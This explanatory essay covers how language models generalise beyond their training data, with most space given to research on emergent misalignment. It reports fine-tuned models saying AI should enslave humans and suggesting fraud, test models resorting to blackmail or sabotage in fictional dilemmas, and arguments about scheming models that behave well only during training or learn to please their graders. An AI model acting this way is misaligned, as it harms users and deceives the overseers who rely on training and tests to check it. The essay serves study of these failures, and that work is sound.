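In *LLMs can't jump* (January 2026), Zahavy argues that language models cannot make discoveries like Einstein's. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: deduction, which draws conclusions from accepted premises; induction, which finds general patterns in many examples; and abduction, which proposes a new explanation for a surprising fact. A common view in AI is that discovery is compression, the search for a short program that explains the observations. Zahavy classes this as induction.

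The argument has two main steps:

1. Induction needs plenty of data, but the data that called for a new theory of gravity were scarce. The only known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit.
2. Deduction cannot supply new axioms, because axioms are what it starts from.

Zahavy concludes that general relativity required abduction, which Einstein performed by imagining physical situations. Zahavy considers language models "structurally incapable" of abduction without models of the physical world to ground their symbols.

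The claim about scarce data has some merit. Experiments had shown that a body's weight and its resistance to acceleration are proportional to within about one part in a billion. General relativity explains this, but a physicist could also add it to Newton's theory as an extra assumption. That assumption and the shift in Mercury's orbit may have taken less space to describe than the mathematics of a new theory, so a compressor given only the measurements might well have kept Newton's theory.

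A language model, however, trains on theories and arguments as well as measurements. Zahavy himself writes that Einstein was also dissatisfied with a conflict between theories, since physics described gravity as a force acting at a distance and electromagnetism as a field. Text from 1911 contained this conflict, and a theory that removed it could shorten the description of physics as a whole. The experiments so far, which used small models, cannot establish whether gradient descent would find such a theory.

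The conclusion also goes further than the premises, because a trained model may be able to propose a new axiom even if compressing the available text doesn't reward it for doing so. For example, talkie produced a few working Python programs, although the loss on old text did not reward writing Python. Zahavy accepts that models could work out the consequences of given axioms, so a system could in principle generate many candidate axioms and test what follows from each. Recognising a good candidate would be harder, because physics has no automatic check comparable to a proof checker in mathematics.

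### Solving open problems in mathematics

In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. In May, for example, one disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The system could not have recalled the answer, because nobody had written it down. This is much stronger evidence than talkie's one-line programs that models can do more than repeat their training text.

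张 quotes Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the study of planetary orbits, who called the result a genuine conceptual advance. Mullainathan thinks the system introduced some new, small-scale abstractions rather than relying on simple brute force. Unlike Einstein's theory, however, the result combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. The result counts against the strict claim that AI can only compress and deduce, but leaves open whether AI could produce a theory as new as general relativity.

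The result is weaker evidence about next-token prediction on its own. A model that perfectly matched its training distribution would continue the statement of an open problem as the people who wrote its training text would, perhaps with known partial results or a remark that the problem is unsolved. Solving the problem means doing something those people could not. Reinforcement learning can reward solutions directly, by favouring attempts that lead to correct answers whether or not they resemble existing text.

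Search can also turn a very rare success into a reliable one. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the decisive idea on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of finding it at least once in a million independent attempts, and a proof checker can identify a successful attempt. Pretraining probably supplied much of the knowledge behind such an idea and made it likely enough for search to find. To measure pretraining's contribution, researchers would have to give the same reinforcement learning and the same number of attempts to models that differ only in their pretraining, such as talkie and its modern twin.

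## How narrow fine-tuning changes behaviour far from its examples

Fine-tuning is a good test of how a model behaves where the loss does not constrain it. The data may contain only a few hundred or a few thousand prompts with replies, and the model's behaviour on any other prompt does not directly affect the loss. But unlike the small networks in the grokking experiments, the model starts with what it learned in pretraining, which becomes part of its inductive bias.

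### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In the best-known case, from early 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and other researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with replies that contained security flaws, which nothing in the data pointed out. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans and suggested fraud as a quick way to make money. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what people want from the model.

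According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes comparisons that help to identify the cause:

| Fine-tuning data | Misalignment on unrelated questions |
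|---|---|
| 6,000 requests answered with insecure code | Strong |
| Only 500 different examples | Little |
| The same requests answered with secure code | None |
| Insecure code that users request for educational purposes | None |

The last comparison kept the original insecure replies and changed only the requests, so learning to produce flawed code doesn't cause the effect by itself. The effect also seems to depend on what supplying such code without warning the user implies about the assistant.

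Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues extended the experiment to ordinary advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health and car maintenance, with both correct and incorrect replies. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the incorrect replies in any of the fields caused broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on the correct ones did not. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

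The strength of the effect varies widely. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports a misalignment rate of 1.3% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model after training on insecure code, and 12.6% after training on bad medical advice. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports results for six smaller models fine-tuned on bad advice mixed with ordinary conversations. Five showed negligible misalignment, and the sixth had a rate of 18%. The added conversations probably helped because the loss also covered normal behaviour on other prompts.

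### Old bird names

Betley, Cocola and colleagues found a similar effect with harmless data. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, on 208 examples in which a user asked for a bird species and the assistant answered with a 19th-century name that is no longer in use. After three passes over these examples, the model answered unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century. It put the number of US states at 38 and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. In another experiment, they trained a model to use the German names of cities that are now in Poland or the Czech Republic, and it began to behave as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s.

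Their explanation compares three assistants that fine-tuning could produce: a modern one, one from the 19th century, and one that is modern except when asked about birds. Suppose the modern assistant gives an old bird name 1% of the time and each of the others does so 50% of the time. If the 208 examples are independent, they are about 10³⁵³ times as probable under either of the other two as under the modern one. The loss therefore strongly favours those two over the modern assistant. But it is the same for both, so it can't explain why the model became old-fashioned on every subject.

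Betley, Cocola and colleagues suggest that the model's prior favours the broad change, writing like a 19th-century speaker on every topic, over the narrow one, doing so only when discussing birds. GPT-4.1's pretraining data included many texts by 19th-century speakers, and presumably none by people who wrote that way only about birds. The broad change can use a representation the model already has, while the narrow one also needs a condition that limits it to birds. The fine-tuning was also brief and used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, so the model had little opportunity to form new representations.

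Related work on bad medical advice gives some evidence for such a prior. At the same level of training performance, models that gave bad advice only on medicine needed larger weights than models that were misaligned in general. The broad solution was therefore more efficient, in the sense used in grokking research. Nobody has made the same measurement for the bird names. Betley, Cocola and colleagues also point out that explaining a result afterwards is different from predicting it.

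Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, changing how the learning rate varied during training to try to reach a narrower solution. They looked for runs with equal or lower training loss but clearly better behaviour elsewhere. They found none among these ordinary variations in training, although models with equal loss can in principle behave differently. In most of their experiments, misalignment rose steadily as the training loss fell.

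### Kinds of speaker learned in pretraining

Wang and colleagues looked for what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity down into many features, and trained it on the model's activity as it processed pretraining text. One feature was especially active on quotations from morally dubious characters, real and fictional. It became more active in all the misaligned models. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o led to misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced them, so the feature helps to cause the behaviour.

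Pretraining indirectly rewards learning features of this kind. A model that can infer from a few lines what sort of person is speaking will better predict the rest of what they say. When fine-tuning later rewards bad advice about cars, strengthening an existing feature is an easy way to lower the loss, but it also changes the model's answers on many other subjects. The inductive bias in fine-tuning therefore comes partly from next-token prediction during pretraining. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) accordingly suggests asking what sort of person would excel at the training task, and how that person might behave in other situations.

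Giordani's *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that fine-tuning wears away the good behaviour that developers added after pretraining, so that older tendencies return. In one example, a Qwen model fine-tuned on insecure code assigned a malicious sentence almost the same probability as the pretrained base model did, while the normal chat version assigned it a much lower one. Giordani also compared the gradients from the insecure code with those from the educational version, in which the replies contained exactly the same tokens. The gradients were often unrelated or pointed in opposite directions.

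Erosion of safety training is probably not the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues found about as much emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. If the effect were only a loss of safety training, fine-tuning should have changed that version little. Zhang and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with their pretrained originals question by question and found correlations averaging about 0.3 on their two larger sets of questions. The originals' behaviour therefore accounts for only about 9% of the variation in how the fine-tuned models behaved.

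The two accounts also overlap, since a model could lose the habits of a helpful assistant by taking on those of another character. The change in behaviour can be easy to undo. OpenAI reports that fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code brought its measured misalignment back to 0%.

### Training that fits two behaviours

Emergent misalignment begins with data that conflict with the model's existing behaviour. In another set of experiments, researchers studied training on data that exactly match what the model already does. They chose pairs of behaviours that agree on all the training prompts and differ on the test prompts. They mostly used a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters.

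In one experiment, every prompt included an instruction to answer in the language given by a tag. The model already did this for both English and Spanish tags. The researchers then fine-tuned it on replies by GPT-4o mini, using only prompts with the English tag. Following the tag and always writing English fit these data equally well. After training, the model often answered in English even when the tag was Spanish. GPT-4o mini also followed Spanish tags, so neither model had behaved this way before the fine-tuning.

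Small changes to the prompts gave different results:

| Instruction in training | Instruction in the test | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| English tag | Spanish tag | Often answers in English |
| Spanish tag | English tag | Still follows the tag |
| English, French or German tag | Spanish tag | Still follows the tag |
| English, British English or Scottish English tag | Spanish tag | Often answers in English |
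| Mention elephants | Mention cats | Still follows the instruction |
| Mention plants | Mention animals | Often mentions plants |

A simple linear example shows how training can change a model that already fits its training examples. Suppose the output is a + b·t, where t is 1 for an English tag and −1 for a Spanish one, and outputs of 1 and −1 mean English and Spanish. A model with a = 0 and b = 1 always follows the tag. If every training example has an English tag and an English output, any weights with a + b = 1 fit perfectly, so the gradient is zero and plain gradient descent changes nothing. But weight decay moves the model towards the smallest weights that still fit, a = b = 0.5. The output for a Spanish tag is then 0, halfway between the two languages.

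This would also explain why varied tags helped. When the tags specify English, French or German, a model can't ignore them without raising its loss. Tags for British and Scottish English do not have the same effect, because a model that always writes some form of English gets the text nearly right.

But the linear model is symmetrical, so it wrongly predicts the same effect when the languages are swapped. The researchers suggest that "always write English" was an easier rule for Qwen to adopt because it had seen far more English than Spanish, but they did not find this explanation very satisfying. Weight decay also doesn't explain why the model stopped obeying the tag before it lost other abilities the training didn't use. The researchers counted only runs in which the model kept over 90% of its original score on a broad test of knowledge.

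Training on GPT-4o mini's replies is another possible cause of the effect. The model still had to learn GPT-4o mini's wording, and paying less attention to the tag may have made this slightly easier. But the effect sometimes appeared even when the model trained on its own replies, where there was almost nothing to gain. It was less common in that case and with reinforcement learning.

Adding general training data did not reliably help either. Even when 90% of the examples were unrelated instructions, the model still learned to ignore the tested instruction in many cases. In *Activation Oracles*, ordinary conversations had suppressed emergent misalignment in most models, but general instructions contain no Spanish tags, so training on them does not penalise a model for ignoring one. The effect was less likely in smaller Qwen models, so there is no sign that it disappears with scale.

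### Predicting where a change will spread

The researchers who ran these experiments doubt that any short theory will predict all the results. Before publishing their work on emergent misalignment, Betley, Evans and their co-authors described possible results to AI safety researchers, who rated the actual ones as highly surprising.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found that after training on political conversations, a model's views shifted less on questions further from the training topics. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* reports that misalignment appears more readily when training and test prompts have a similar underlying structure. These findings help to identify prompts at risk, but not to predict which of two behaviours a model will adopt on them.

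Measurements inside a model can provide information that the training data do not contain. Zhang and colleagues recorded how a model's internal activity responded to each test question before fine-tuning. A statistical model using these records could predict 20 to 50% of the variation in how well the fine-tuned model behaved across questions. The statistical model had to learn from the same fine-tuned model's results on other questions, so the method cannot yet predict the effect of a new dataset before fine-tuning.

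Narrow fine-tuning can also change a model's internal activity on text unrelated to the fine-tuning data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' internal activity on the first few tokens of random text before and after narrow fine-tuning. Adding the difference to a model's activity made it write text that resembled the fine-tuning data. Part of the change was therefore present on almost any input, as one would expect if training did not reward limiting the change to the fine-tuning subject.

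A harmless case from a commercial product shows how hard such spread can be to notice. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI describes how its models began to mention goblins. During reinforcement learning for an optional "Nerdy" personality, a reward had accidentally favoured metaphors about such creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent in its responses as in others. The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without it. Later fine-tuning on the models' own outputs may have spread the habit further.

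### Counting the bad solutions

When behaviour outside the training data is hard to predict, one might try to estimate the danger by counting the goals a model could have. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses models that would behave well in training only because this helps them pursue some other goal later. Many goals could motivate such a model, and far fewer are goals its developers intended, yet all of these models could score equally well in training. The counting argument concludes that, without other evidence, we should take seriously the possibility that training produces a model of the unwanted kind. Carlsmith relies on a loose version of the argument and does not claim that every goal is equally likely.

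Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that similar reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise at all. For any training set, the functions that fit it and fail on new data vastly outnumber those that fit it and succeed. Real networks still do much better than a learner that picks uniformly among the functions that fit, as the experiments with seven-input functions showed. Counting functions equally therefore predicts the results of training poorly.

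The emergent misalignment and bird-name results support this criticism. A model could use old bird names and behave in an old-fashioned way on any of countless sets of other prompts. Only a few of those possibilities amount to a consistent 19th-century speaker, but training produced something close to one. Inductive bias therefore mattered more than the number of alternatives. It also favoured behaviour that nobody had asked for, so rejecting the counting argument is no reason to expect the intended result.

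Neural networks' success on new data is also weaker evidence against Carlsmith's concern than it may seem, because it has mostly been shown on new samples from the training distribution, where a model with a hidden goal would behave just as well as one without. To estimate the probability of each kind of model, researchers would have to weight the possible solutions by how readily training reaches them, for instance by how much parameter space they fill. Nobody can yet do this for the goals of a large language model.

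### Whether values carry over as well as abilities

Some alignment researchers accept that networks favour simple solutions but argue that this helps abilities much more than values. Their main reason is that general ability lowers almost any loss, so even a flawed set of mathematics problems teaches some mathematics. When the examples of good conduct are flawed, however, the simplest rule that fits the grades may not be the one the developers intended. The model may instead learn to please whoever grades it, since this can earn a better score than sincere concern for people.

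They also argue that feedback from the world corrects mistakes in ability but not in values. A model that has learned a wrong formula may find and fix the error when its program fails. A model that has learned to value flattery gets no such signal, and would judge any change to its values by those it already has.

The first half of this argument needs some qualifying, because abilities often fail on unfamiliar inputs too. The models that learned to add numbers of up to 15 digits mostly failed on slightly longer ones, and they could not correct themselves without a way to check their answers. The half about values is easier to test, because developers can train a model to behave well in one setting and measure its behaviour in another.

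Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, did this with older versions of Anthropic's Claude. Their tests put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmail or sabotaging research. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and averaged the results of three such tests:

| Fine-tuning data | Size in tokens | Rate of misaligned behaviour |
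|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant acts well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | 30 million | 3% |
| More data of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

All the examples of similar dilemmas showed the assistant doing the right thing, but adding its reasons made a much larger difference than showing the actions alone. The advice dataset was the least similar to the tests, because it contained ordinary chats in which the user had to make the decision, yet it worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size. Its quality mattered, since the rate rose to 19% when the researchers skipped having Claude rewrite each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act.

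The advice data also gave the best results on a broader automated assessment of behaviour. Training on similar dilemmas lowered the rate on the original tests without improving the broader measures. A developer who looked only at the original tests could have thought the problem was solved.

Another of their experiments used documents instead of conversations, which makes it closer to ordinary pretraining. The researchers trained a base model on texts about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, followed by a small amount of general chat data. This lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. But in *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, texts about subjects such as factory farming changed the opinions a model gave when asked directly, but not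 its behaviour on other tasks. One difference is that Anthropic's documents described how the assistant itself should act.

These results contradict any strong claim that values cannot carry over to new situations, but they give little support to the hope that good values will spread by default. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on similar dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. The researchers improved their datasets by testing many versions on the dilemmas, so the final rates partly reflect that selection. They acknowledge that their tests cover a limited range of situations and that they do not fully understand why the methods work.

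Fine-tuning on 208 bird names can change a model's behaviour on every subject, while thousands of good examples have only a local effect. This may be because the bird names are consistent with fewer characters. A modern assistant would almost never give only archaic names, so the bird data are strong evidence for a different kind of speaker. The good examples are weaker evidence because Claude Sonnet 4 already behaved well in most of the dilemmas, and refusing to blackmail someone is consistent with many characters, including one that has only learned to recognise this kind of test. Examples that include the assistant's reasons are consistent with fewer characters. On this view, good conduct spreads further when the training data would be unlikely from a model without good values. Nobody has tested this directly, for example by measuring how probable each dataset is under different characters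 before fine-tuning.
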